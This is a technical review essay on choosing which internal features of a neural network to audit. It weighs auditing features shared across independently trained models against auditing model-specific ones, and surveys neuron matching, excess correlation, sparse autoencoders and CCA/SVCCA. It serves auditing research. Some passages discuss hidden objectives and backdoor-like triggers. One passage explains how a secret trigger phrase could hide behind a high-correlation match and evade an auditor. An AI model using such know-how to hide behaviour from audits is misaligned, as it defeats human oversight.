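# Using agreement between independently trained networks to choose which internal features to audit

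## The proposal to audit shared features first

Auditing a neural network by its features means looking inside a trained model for signs of hidden or harmful behaviour, in addition to testing its outputs. Large models have far more features than people can examine, so auditors need a way to choose which to examine first. One proposal is to compare the model with others trained separately on similar data and start with the features that appear in all of them. The idea comes from research into whether separate training runs produce the same internal representations, and a rule suited to that research may not suit a safety audit.

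### What an auditor has to look through

A network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each position in a list is a neuron, and the number there for a given input is the neuron's activation. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a neuron has a new activation at every token. In image networks, "neuron" usually means a channel, a single pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the picture.

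A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in a picture or the fact that a passage is in French. Sometimes a single neuron represents a single feature, but often a neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Under this hypothesis, a feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons.

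Researchers usually recover these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small model trained to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary's entries are called latents. To guess what a latent stands for, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly.

Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. At one minute per latent, a person working full time would need about 280 years to read through the largest SAE. Every new model also needs a new SAE and a new round of interpretation, as Wu and Che (2026) point out in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*.

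Auditors already use SAE features, so they must have some way of choosing which to examine. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document Anthropic published alongside the model) uses SAE features to study what happens inside the model during misaligned behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, has an explicit selection rule. Its SAE tool runs the target model on 50 prompts and keeps the 50 most active features at each token. A language model then discards features that look syntactic, along with token positions where the active features form no coherent cluster. This rule is sensible and takes little compute, but strong activity on 50 prompts is a weak guide to what a model might do on another prompt. Choosing features by agreement between independently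 trained networks might be a better rule.

### Where the proposal comes from

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared small language models that differed only in their random starting points. They propose in the introduction that researchers prioritize shared features, since even if not all features recur, "those which are common across models are likely to be more fundamental". By their measure, only 1–5% of neurons were universal (the usual term in this literature for shared).

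To support the claim that common features are more fundamental, they cite earlier work on machine translation. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) ranked neurons by how well they correlated with neurons in other translation networks. They then ran ablations, which remove the contribution of a neuron or feature and measure how the output changes. Setting highly shared neurons to zero damaged the translations much more than setting unshared ones to zero.

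An earlier paper, *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), examined whether image networks that reach nearly the same accuracy from different starting points also learn the same features. It found that some features recur reliably while others do not. The paper did not propose an order for inspecting features, but its suggestions for future work included testing how removing the rare, poorly matched neurons would affect performance, and whether some features settle early in training and change little afterwards. Most of the later debate is an attempt to answer those two questions.

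Olah and colleagues then generalized the observation, hypothesizing that analogous features, and analogous circuits connecting them, form across models and tasks. Their best cases were low-level visual features such as curve detectors, which they found in four different image architectures. They called their evidence "anecdotal" and cautioned that correlation doesn't prove two features are the same, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would fire on many of the same pictures yet differ in important ways. They suggested that if the strongest form of the hypothesis held, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and consult it for each new model.

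Auditing shared features first saves work, whether or not those features are more important, because a shared feature needs interpreting only once and the interpretation carries over from model to model. This is a nearly decisive reason for someone who wants to know how language models work in general, since they should study what many models have in common. But an auditor has to find out whether something is wrong with one particular model, and a feature can be typical of all language models without bearing on that at all.

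### Why neurons have no fixed order

It would be convenient if one could check for agreement by comparing neuron 7 in one network with neuron 7 in another. This fails for a simple mathematical reason. In the feed-forward layers of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the computation is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

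Here $x$ is the input to the layer, the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ are the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. Row $j$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ determines what activates neuron $j$, and column $j$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ determines what the neuron contributes to later layers.

Now shuffle the neurons. A permutation matrix $P$ reorders the rows of $W_{\text{in}}$ and the entries of $b_{\text{in}}$, and its transpose reorders the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ to match. Because $\sigma$ treats every neuron alike, shuffling before it or after it makes no difference, and the two shuffles cancel:

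$$W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}\sigma(PW_{\text{in}}x + Pb_{\text{in}}) = W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}P\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}})$$

If one neuron contributes $3\sigma(2x)$ and another contributes $5\sigma(-x)$, the layer's output is their sum, which is the same in either order. The first layer of the networks that Li and colleagues trained has 96 channels, which can be ordered in about $10^{150}$ ways without changing the function. With random starting weights, all these orderings are equally likely, so a neuron's position carries no information about its role.

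Any comparison therefore has to begin by matching each neuron with the neuron in the other network that behaves most like it on the same inputs. Matching corrects for differences in neuron order, but networks trained from different starting points differ in more than order, and how much they agree after matching is an empirical question. In some parts of a network, reordering is not the only change that preserves the computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that no operation singles out individual axes in a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. One can rotate that whole space and adjust the surrounding weights without changing the computation, so individual neurons there need not mean anything or recur in another network.

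### Four senses of universality

Two networks can agree in quite different respects, and Gurnee and colleagues separate four of them.

- *Functional* universality concerns only inputs and outputs. Do two language models predict the same next token?
- *Algorithmic* universality concerns the steps in between. Does a transformer trained to sort lists always learn the same sorting algorithm?
- *Representational* universality concerns the information that a network holds. Does every language model represent a token's absolute position in the text?
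- *Implementation* universality concerns individual parts. Does each separately trained model develop its own neuron for French?

Two models can agree in one sense but not in another. Both might represent position, for example, but one in a single neuron and the other across dozens. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* gives a real case from transformers with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters that compare numbers. Models in the Qwen family share a method, in which a few attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) write the relevant signal. In other families the signal emerges much earlier and is spread over many components, though the behaviour is similar.

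Barez and colleagues divide universality more coarsely, into a weak form, in which models converge on similar algorithms or computational patterns, and a strong form, in which the representations themselves converge. They find decent support for the weak form but regard the evidence for the strong form as fragile. This poses a difficulty for the audit proposal, which needs models to agree in their representations or implementation. An auditor can't identify which features to examine just from knowing that two models give the same answers.

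### Network seeds and dictionary seeds

Whether a feature counts as shared also depends on how the networks being compared differ. Researchers can vary a model's size, architecture, training data or training method. Gurnee and colleagues varied only the random seed, which they took to be the smallest possible change, to get a rough bound on the agreement to expect under larger changes.

Comparisons that use SAEs involve two kinds of seed, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions. A network seed sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training data, so two network seeds give two independently trained networks. A dictionary seed sets the starting point of an SAE, so two dictionary seeds can give two descriptions of the same network.

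Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds often have fewer than half their features in common. They find that frequent and semantically clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary. The network is the same each time, so none of this disagreement comes from it. Likewise, a latent's reappearance under every dictionary seed shows that the method finds it reliably, but the latent may still be peculiar to the one network under study.

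Comparing SAEs from two different networks mixes differences between the networks with differences between the SAE training runs. A latent with no counterpart might be a feature that the other network never learned, or one that the other SAE missed. A useful control is to measure how well two SAEs trained on the same network agree, then see how much further agreement falls when the networks differ too. Training another SAE takes much less compute than training another language model, so much of the evidence about recurring SAE features comes from the less informative experiment, which changes only the SAE's random seed.

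### Three claims in one

"More fundamental" is vague, and for an audit it has to mean something testable. It could mean that shared features are more causally important, so that ablating them changes the output more. It could mean that they are more stable: they survive further training and behave the same way on new data, so that an auditor's notes remain valid after the next update. Or it could mean that they are more trustworthy, in the sense that they are real parts of the network's computation and not artefacts of the SAE, and that the labels people give them are accurate. (A trustworthy feature in this sense need not be a harmless one. An accurately labelled feature for deception could recur in every model.)

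Features can recur across independently trained networks for several reasons. If the data and the task push every successful network towards a feature, then removing it should hurt performance, further training on similar data should preserve it, and chance is a poor explanation for its presence. But Li and colleagues suggest that different networks relearn a neuron because it is "important enough, independent enough, or privileged enough in some other way", which would allow a neuron to recur without being important. Even an important feature may not be what an auditor is looking for. Many of the most widely shared neurons in the translation networks of Bau and colleagues tracked a word's position in the sentence, which helps translation but is of little use to someone looking for a hidden objective.

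Networks can share a representation that has little effect on their predictions. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models encode information about correctness in similar ways, yet removing that information changed only 1.5% of a model's predictions. That figure is provisional because the ablation covered a smaller set of problems than the evidence for sharing did.

A recurring feature's label can also be wrong. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) examined SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 that seemed to control translation, and found 22 in each model that recurred in all four language settings. Amplifying a true translation switch should strengthen the behaviour, and ablating it should weaken the behaviour by a similar amount. One feature per model passed this test. These features recurred across languages within one network, not across networks trained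 from different seeds, so the result does not directly refute the proposal. It does show that a feature can recur where its label predicts without having the effect the label implies.

Stability and importance don't always go together. A network may depend heavily on a feature that the next round of training changes, and a direction that later layers ignore may stay the same because nothing depends on it. An auditor could also mislabel a feature that is both important and stable, for example by labeling a fur detector "dog".

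The rival proposal is to audit the features unique to the model first. The argument is that a hidden objective trained into one model should have no counterpart in the others. Wu and Che follow this approach by isolating whatever in a new model can't be reconstructed from a library of shared features and treating it as a signal for the auditor.

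## Matching single neurons between networks

An auditor who wants to start with either shared or unique features must first tell them apart. The oldest method is to run the same inputs through two networks and look for pairs of neurons, one from each, that activate together. Published results range from most of a layer's neurons having a counterpart in the other network to almost none. Much of that disagreement comes from differences in how researchers pair neurons and what they count as a match.

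### From activations to pairs

Take two networks, A and B, and a large set of inputs. Run every input through both and record each neuron's activation at every token or picture position. Then compute the correlation between every neuron $i$ in A and every neuron $j$ in B:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(x_i-\mu_i)(y_j-\mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the two neurons' activations, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activations. The correlation is 1 if the activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Dividing by the standard deviations removes differences in scale, so a neuron can match another whose activations are ten times larger.

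The result is a table with a row for each neuron in A and a column for each neuron in B. Here is an invented example with three neurons in each network:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

*Free matching* pairs each neuron in A with the neuron in B that correlates with it most, even if another neuron in A already has that match. A1 and A2 both match B1, and A3 matches B2. The average correlation is 0.85, and all three neurons in A look shared.

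*One-to-one matching* uses each neuron in B only once and picks the assignment with the largest total correlation. Of the six possible assignments, the best is A1–B1, A2–B3 and A3–B2, with a total correlation of 1.90. A2 now has a correlation of only 0.20 and looks model-specific, though only the matching method has changed. A likely explanation for such a table is that network A uses two neurons for a feature that network B represents with one.

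One-to-one matching can even separate a good pair. If A1 and B3 had a correlation of 0.30 instead of 0.10, the assignment with the highest total, 1.95, would pair A1 with B3 and A2 with B1, even though A1 and B1 would still be each other's closest match.

A weakness of free matching is that the result depends on which network one starts from. In the example, every neuron in A has a good partner in B, but B3 has no partner in A better than 0.25. Some researchers therefore keep only *mutual nearest neighbours*, pairs in which each neuron is the other's best match. This leaves A1–B1 and A3–B2, with A2 again unmatched.

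### The original experiment

Li and colleagues applied both free and one-to-one matching to four image classifiers with nearly the same design as AlexNet, a well-known early deep network. The four differed only in their random starting weights, and their accuracy on the ImageNet dataset ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers computed correlations over the whole ImageNet validation set and compared neurons only within the same layer.

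In the first layer, the best correlations under free matching ranged from near 1 down to about 0.3, so some neurons had almost perfect counterparts and others had no close match. The two matching rules agreed on most neurons, especially the well-matched ones. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six filters to represent faces where the other uses five, which leaves the sixth filter with an almost unrelated partner.

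Agreement fell quickly with depth up to the fourth layer. The share of neurons with no match correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first convolutional layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Correlation detects only linear relationships, but repeating the one-to-one matching with mutual information, which also detects non-linear ones, gave much the same results. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer were unchanged.

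A neuron that matches no single neuron in another network may still match a weighted combination of several. Suppose network A has two uncorrelated neurons with activations $u$ and $v$ of equal variance, while network B has $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$. The highest correlation between a neuron in A and a neuron in B is only 0.71, but the two neurons in A together predict both neurons in B perfectly. The two pairs share a subspace, which is the set of all weighted combinations of a group of neurons.

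To look for such cases, Li and colleagues fitted a linear map $W$ that predicts all the activations $Y$ of a layer in one network from the activations $X$ of the same layer in another:

$$\min_W \; \lVert Y - WX \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |W_{ij}|$$

The second term penalizes every nonzero weight, so a larger $\lambda$ forces the map to use fewer neurons per prediction. In the first two layers, a fairly strong penalty removed most of the weights and hardly raised the error. At a good compromise between sparsity and error, the map used an average of 4.7 neurons to predict each neuron in the first layer and 2.5 in the second.

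They then pooled the neurons of both networks and merged them into groups step by step, starting with the pair that had the largest prediction weight between them. In the first layer, most of the earliest merges joined one neuron from each network. Slightly larger groups included one with four neurons from each network that spanned similar subspaces. Another clustering method found four neurons in one network and three in the other that all responded to green objects, an unequal split that one-to-one matching cannot represent.

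Li and colleagues conclude that networks learn common subspaces but not the same individual neurons within them. The evidence for this is good in the two layers nearest the pixels but weak in the three later convolutional layers. In those later layers, the prediction error never fell below 0.38, compared with 0.16 in the first layer, and the researchers say they do not fully understand why.

### A stricter measure and a bleaker result

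Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, looked for shared subspaces more systematically and found very few. They treat a neuron's activations over a set of inputs as a vector $\mathbf{z}$. A group of neurons $X$ in one network matches a group $Y$ in the other if each group can nearly reconstruct every neuron in the other:

$$\mathrm{dist}(\mathbf{z}_x, \mathrm{span}(\mathbf{z}_Y)) \le \epsilon\,|\mathbf{z}_x| \;\text{ for all } x \in X, \qquad \mathrm{dist}(\mathbf{z}_y, \mathrm{span}(\mathbf{z}_X)) \le \epsilon\,|\mathbf{z}_y| \;\text{ for all } y \in Y$$

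The span of a group is the subspace its vectors generate, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error. The union of any two matches is also a match, so there is a single largest one. An algorithm finds it by starting with every neuron in both layers, discarding any that the other network's remaining neurons cannot reconstruct, and repeating until no more can be discarded. The similarity score is the fraction of neurons that remain.

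The experiments used two families of image networks, VGG and ResNet, with five random starting points in each comparison. Most convolutional layers scored very low, and in deep networks the score was almost zero. Layers near the input scored higher, as did layers near the output when the networks were accurate. But even in those layers, almost no single neurons or small groups of neurons matched.

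Much of the conflict between this result and that of Li and colleagues comes from their different measures. For two single neurons with mean-zero activations, the relative distance in the definition equals $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A correlation of 0.5, the level Li and colleagues used when counting unmatched neurons, corresponds to a distance of 0.87. A tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.3$ requires a correlation of at least 0.95.

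The score can also miss partial agreement among larger groups entirely. Suppose 80% of every neuron's variance comes from signals common to both networks and 20% from signals specific to its own network. Any combination of neurons in the other network then reconstructs it with an error of at least $\sqrt{0.20} \approx 0.45$, so at a tolerance of 0.4 the score is zero. The elimination procedure makes this worse, because discarding one neuron can remove what is needed to reconstruct others. A correlation table scores each pair separately, so one poor match doesn't affect the other scores.

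The two papers mostly agree on how matching varies with depth. Both find the middle layers hardest to match and the earliest ones easier. Wang and colleagues attribute the similarity near the input to early filters having few parameters and all receiving the same data. They attribute the similarity near the output to the fact that two accurate classifiers must give nearly the same answers. If they are right, high agreement at either end of a network is weak evidence that training favours particular features.

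They also ask whether two networks learn different representations or subspace matching is the wrong measure. I think subspace matching is too strict for an auditor. It tests whether one network's neurons could replace another's, but an auditor mainly wants to know whether a neuron already interpreted in one network is a good guide to a neuron in another, and partial agreement can be enough for that.

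### Matching across architectures

Li et al. and Wang et al. compared networks of identical design. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended matching to eight vision models that differed in architecture and training task, including classifiers, models trained without labels and image generators. A feature may appear at a different depth in each model, so the method compares neurons from all layers. It also resizes their activation maps to a common grid so that the correlation reflects where in an image each neuron responds.

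A generator cannot take an arbitrary picture as input, so the researchers had it produce 1,600 pictures and ran the other models on those. They kept a pair of neurons if each was among the other's five closest matches. Neurons in several models counted as common if they all matched the same neuron in the generator. After merging near-duplicates, the researchers typically found around 50 shared concepts, such as object parts, colours and contours.

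Some single neurons match across these very different models, which is good evidence that some features come from the data and not from one architecture. But the matches cover only around 50 concepts, and some of their labels are imprecise. In one picture of a dog whose tongue was not visible, matched neurons in two models both activated where the tongue would normally be. An auditor might label that pair "tongue" when both neurons track the surroundings in which tongues usually appear.

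### Choosing a baseline

A large network has thousands of candidate matches for a neuron in another network, so the best one will correlate to some degree with almost any neuron. A raw correlation therefore means little without an estimate of the correlation to expect if individual neurons had no special role.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, trained pairs of small image networks at widths up to 32 times the standard one and measured the average correlation between neurons under the best one-to-one matching. The correlation stayed nearly constant as the networks widened. At all but the narrowest widths, it was higher between two untrained networks with random weights than between two trained ones.

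A second experiment complicates this apparently decisive evidence against shared neurons. Brown and colleagues applied a random rotation to a layer, which replaces each neuron with a random mixture of all the neurons in that layer, and froze the result. They then retrained the later layers, moving through the network one layer at a time. The later layers could not undo the rotations, and accuracy fell about as far as if the frozen layers had never been trained. They conclude that the choice of axes matters to a network, but that many different choices work equally well.

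Individual axes can matter because each layer's nonlinear function acts on every neuron separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term *privileged basis* for a layer where the architecture singles out axes in this way. Features in such a layer are more likely to line up with single neurons, but are not guaranteed to.

A rotation is also a better baseline than an untrained network. Rotating a trained layer changes what each neuron responds to but preserves all the layer's information and every distance between inputs. If two networks share information but their individual neurons are arbitrary, the best matches should be equally good before and after the rotation. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) ran this comparison on image networks and found above-chance alignment across random seeds, architectures and training datasets.

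Some of those tests used the same ResNet20 design as Brown and colleagues, so the conclusions probably differ because of the baselines. The outputs of random filters stay close to the raw pixels, which are identical for both networks, so untrained neurons can correlate well without representing anything useful. The rotated baseline is more relevant to an audit because it tests whether a particular neuron recurs, rather than whether the layer's information does.

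Gurnee and colleagues built the rotated baseline into a score for each neuron, the *excess correlation*:

$$E_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{m=1}^{K}\left(\max_{j}\, r_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_{j}\, \tilde{r}_{ij}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of other models, $r_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$, and the tilde marks correlations with the rotated version of $m$. The first term is the neuron's best correlation with any neuron in model $m$. The second is its best correlation after the neurons within each layer of $m$ are mixed by a random matrix that is approximately a rotation. The excess correlation is the difference between the two terms, averaged over the other models. If a neuron's best correlations average 0.75 and the rotated ones average 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.55. Because both terms take a maximum over the same number of candidates, the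 subtraction also corrects for that number.

### Shared neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues computed this score for five versions of GPT2-medium, an older language model with a few hundred million parameters, each trained from a different seed. They compared every neuron with every neuron in the other versions, regardless of layer, using 100 million tokens of text. In the model they examined, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in GPT2-small.

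These percentages depend on the cut-off, and Gurnee and colleagues say there is "no principled threshold" for calling a neuron universal. A neuron scoring 0.49 hardly differs from one scoring 0.51, so auditors have reason to rank neurons by score instead of sorting them into shared and not shared.

The ranking seems fairly robust to the choice of comparison model. A neuron's best correlation differed by an average of 0.049 between the most and least favourable models, or 0.105 among the shared neurons. So when only the seed differs, one or two extra networks should identify most of what five would.

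Shared neurons activate rarely but sometimes very strongly, as one would expect of neurons that each respond to one specific thing. The other neurons' activations roughly follow a bell curve, as a sum of many unrelated signals would. Shared neurons also usually have large weights. Because training penalized large weights, Gurnee and colleagues take them as a sign that a neuron is important, though testing this directly requires ablation.

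By inspecting neurons and then running several hundred automated tests, they sorted many of the shared neurons into families:

| Family | What activates the neurons | Where they are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or piece of a word | First two layers |
| Alphabet (a kind of unigram neuron) | One letter, and to a lesser extent tokens that begin with it; found for 18 of 26 letters | As for unigram |
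| Previous-token | The token before the current one, such as a comma | Layers 4–6 |
| Position | The token's place in the text | Layers 0–2 |
| Syntax | Grammatical properties such as negation or plurals | No particular depth |
| Semantic | Topics and contexts, such as places in Canada or medical abstracts | Not reported |

In the later layers, almost all the shared neurons raise or lower the probability of a coherent group of next tokens. One, for example, affects numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.

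Many shared neurons have near-duplicates within the same model, including 105 that respond to the start of a text. One-to-one matching would work badly for these neurons whenever two models had different numbers of copies. Gurnee and colleagues offer several explanations for the duplicates. An important one for audits is that the copies may respond alike to a common feature while each also responds to a different set of rare ones.

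*Complete or Sparse* (2026) supports the link between recurrence and interpretability. In all twelve directed comparisons among four image networks, neurons that scored higher on an automatic interpretability measure had better matches in the other network. The relationship also held in three language models, though more weakly.

### Larger models

Gurnee and colleagues wondered whether shared neurons become scarcer as models grow, because GPT2-small had a higher share of them, but they had no larger models with several seeds to check. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* by comparing similarly sized models from different families, with up to 30 billion parameters for language and 5 billion for vision.

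Different families of language model split text into tokens differently, so their activations do not line up. The researchers cut the text only where both models have a token boundary, then average each neuron's activations over each piece. If one model splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy" and the other into "unh" and "appy", they treat the whole word as one piece. They then keep the pairs of neurons, one from each model, that are each other's nearest neighbours.

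The number of shared neurons $R$ grows with the total number of neurons $N$ as a power law, $R = cN^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision. A model with 50 times as many neurons would therefore have only 7 to 15 times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction would fall to 14–31% of its earlier value. The same procedure on untrained networks found very few matches, and their number did not grow steadily. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so these counts are not comparable with the 1–5% from GPT-2.

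The proposed explanation is about limited space. Suppose features have importance $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$, where $r$ is a feature's rank and $\beta > 1$, and the network divides a budget proportional to $N$ between them. Let $s_r$ measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates feature $r$. Maximizing $\sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r)$ under the budget gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

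for features ranked above a cut-off $r_0$, and zero for the rest. The total cost grows as $r_0^{\beta}$, so $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. Important features get clean neurons that recur in other models, and less important ones stay mixed together in ways that differ from model to model. The observed exponents correspond to $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

The model assumes the link between importance and recurrence without testing it, so it does not justify auditing shared neurons first. "Importance" here also means usefulness for reducing the training loss, so a behaviour that appears in one conversation in a million would rank very low.

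The model does correctly predict that shared neurons become more selective as networks grow while the rest do not. The shared neurons also shift towards specialized material such as code and mathematics. In one case study, Dravid and colleagues used a single shared neuron from a 6.9-billion-parameter model to pick JavaScript functions out of mixed code. It recovered almost exactly the right set, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 0.98. An unshared neuron that also activated on JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection. This compares only one pair of neurons, but it suggests that shared neurons in large models may be more informative than the letter and position detectors in GPT-2.

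### Axes without a nonlinearity

All the language-model results so far concern neurons inside the feed-forward layers, where a nonlinearity distinguishes individual axes from other directions. The residual stream, the running total that connects the layers, has no such nonlinearity. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether its axes are therefore arbitrary.

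One study recorded residual-stream activations from 12 language models in six families, averaged over the tokens of each of 627 sentences. With Pythia-160M as the reference, it used some of the sentences to pair each axis in one model with the most correlated axis in the other, then measured the correlation on the remaining sentences. The mean correlation was 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was 0.021 before rounding and was positive in all 12 pairs. A second Pythia-160M with a different seed aligned better overall, at 0.30, but its gap was about the same size.

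So the axes are not quite arbitrary. The gap was close to zero in untrained networks and grew during training. One possible cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately and so treats the model's axes differently from other directions.

The gap is tiny, though, and very different distributions could produce the same mean. Every axis might be slightly better aligned than chance, or about 3.5% of axes might have an excess of 0.6 and the rest none. The second possibility would resemble the GPT-2 results, where only a few neurons recur clearly.

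de Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that would align each pair best, and it did far better than the models' own axes in every case. Most of what two models have in common in the residual stream therefore lies along directions that no single axis captures.

### Consequences for an audit of neurons

Auditing shared neurons first would give a manageable list for GPT2-medium. At one minute each, a person could read all 1,253 in about 21 hours, compared with more than 1,600 hours for the whole model. Many would be easy to interpret. But the list leaves out 98.7% of the neurons, and much of it concerns letters, word pieces and grammar. Gurnee and colleagues count the low percentage of shared neurons as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of a network's behaviour.

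Matching single neurons also works poorly for the rival proposal, which is to audit model-specific features. If "model-specific" means "has no matching neuron", then about 97,000 neurons in GPT2-medium qualify, far too many to treat as suspicious. For some of them, a group of neurons in the other network represents the same feature. Others fall just below the matching threshold. One-to-one matching would also leave some neurons without a partner they would otherwise have. An auditor looking for unique features would at least have to rule out these explanations, for example with the sparse regression that Li and colleagues used.

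A high correlation can also hide what an auditor is looking for. For example, a neuron in the audited model and its match in a comparison model might both respond to legal text, on a million of the 100 million tokens. The neuron in the audited model might also respond, equally strongly, to a secret trigger phrase that covers 100 tokens. The correlation between the two neurons would still be above 0.999, and the trigger wouldn't affect it at all if the phrase never occurred in the text used for matching. The auditor would copy the label "legal text" from the other model and look no further. Checking the inputs on which the two neurons disagree most would reveal the trigger, but only if the phrase occurred in that text.

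## Comparing subspaces with CCA, SVCCA and CKA

Researchers compare whole subspaces to find information that two networks share but spread differently over their neurons, because these comparisons don't depend on the choice of axes. The measures they use can show that two layers hold similar information, but most produce only a single similarity score, which doesn't identify features for an auditor to inspect.

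### Correlating combinations of neurons

Network A again has two uncorrelated neurons, $u$ and $v$, now each with variance 1, and network B has the neurons $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$. Each neuron in A has a correlation of about 0.71 in absolute value with each neuron in B, so no matching rule can find a good pair, but linear combinations of the neurons match perfectly.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA), a statistical method from the 1930s, searches for such combinations. Let $x$ and $y$ be the activations of the two layers on the same input. CCA looks for the weights $w$ and $s$ that make the combinations $w^\top x$ and $s^\top y$ correlate as strongly as possible:

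$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,s}\; \frac{w^\top \Sigma_{xy}\, s}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_{xx}\, w}\,\sqrt{s^\top \Sigma_{yy}\, s}}$$

The matrices $\Sigma_{xx}$ and $\Sigma_{yy}$ hold the covariances within each layer, and $\Sigma_{xy}$ holds those between the layers. After the first pair of combinations, CCA repeatedly finds the best pair that is uncorrelated with all earlier pairs, until the smaller layer has no dimensions left. This gives a ranked list of canonical directions, each with a canonical correlation between 0 and 1.

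One calculation gives the whole list. The canonical correlations are the singular values of $\Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}\Sigma_{xy}\Sigma_{yy}^{-1/2}$, that is, the factors by which this matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions. In the example, $\Sigma_{xx}$ and $\Sigma_{yy}$ are both the identity matrix, which leaves

$$\Sigma_{xy} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

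This matrix only rotates and reflects, so both singular values are 1. CCA therefore finds that the two layers span the same subspace.

The canonical correlations stay the same under any invertible linear transformation of either layer, meaning any remixing of the neurons that another remixing could undo. A good argument for this invariance is that remixing a layer's activations and applying the inverse to the next layer's weights does not change what the network computes.

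### SVCCA

Plain CCA treats a direction that barely varies the same as one that dominates the layer. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, therefore put a filter in front of it. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis has four steps:

1. Run the same inputs through both networks and subtract each neuron's mean activation.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to each layer, which finds its directions of greatest variance, and keep enough of the top ones to explain 99% of the variance.
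3. Run CCA on what remains of the two layers, which gives pairs of directions ranked by correlation.
4. Average the correlations if a single score is needed.

The paper gives an example of why the filter matters. Suppose we compare a 50-dimensional layer with two 200-dimensional layers, each of which contains those 50 dimensions exactly. The remaining 150 dimensions are noise in one of the larger layers and useful in the other. CCA returns fifty correlations of 1 in both cases. If the noise has little variance, the filter removes it, which distinguishes the two cases.

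Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and used SVCCA to rank the directions in each layer. Restricting a layer of 512 neurons to its top 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as using the whole layer. Reaching that accuracy by keeping random neurons, or the most active ones, required far more than 25. Even 100 well-chosen neurons could not preserve the accuracy of the top 20 directions, which suggests that each direction is spread across at least five neurons on average.

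This experiment doesn't establish that shared directions matter most, because it compared them with single neurons and not with the layer's own highest-variance directions. The shared directions may have mattered because they were shared or because they had high variance. Erasing shared directions, as Bau and colleagues did in translation networks, is a more direct test.

SVCCA can also compare a network with itself at different points in training. Layers settled into their final form in order from the input upward, except for the very top ones. Raghu and colleagues used this to save computation by freezing the lower layers partway through training, which also slightly improved accuracy on new images. The lower layers of a residual network and a plain convolutional network were noticeably similar to each other, and the higher layers were progressively less so.

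### Networks that generalize and networks that memorize

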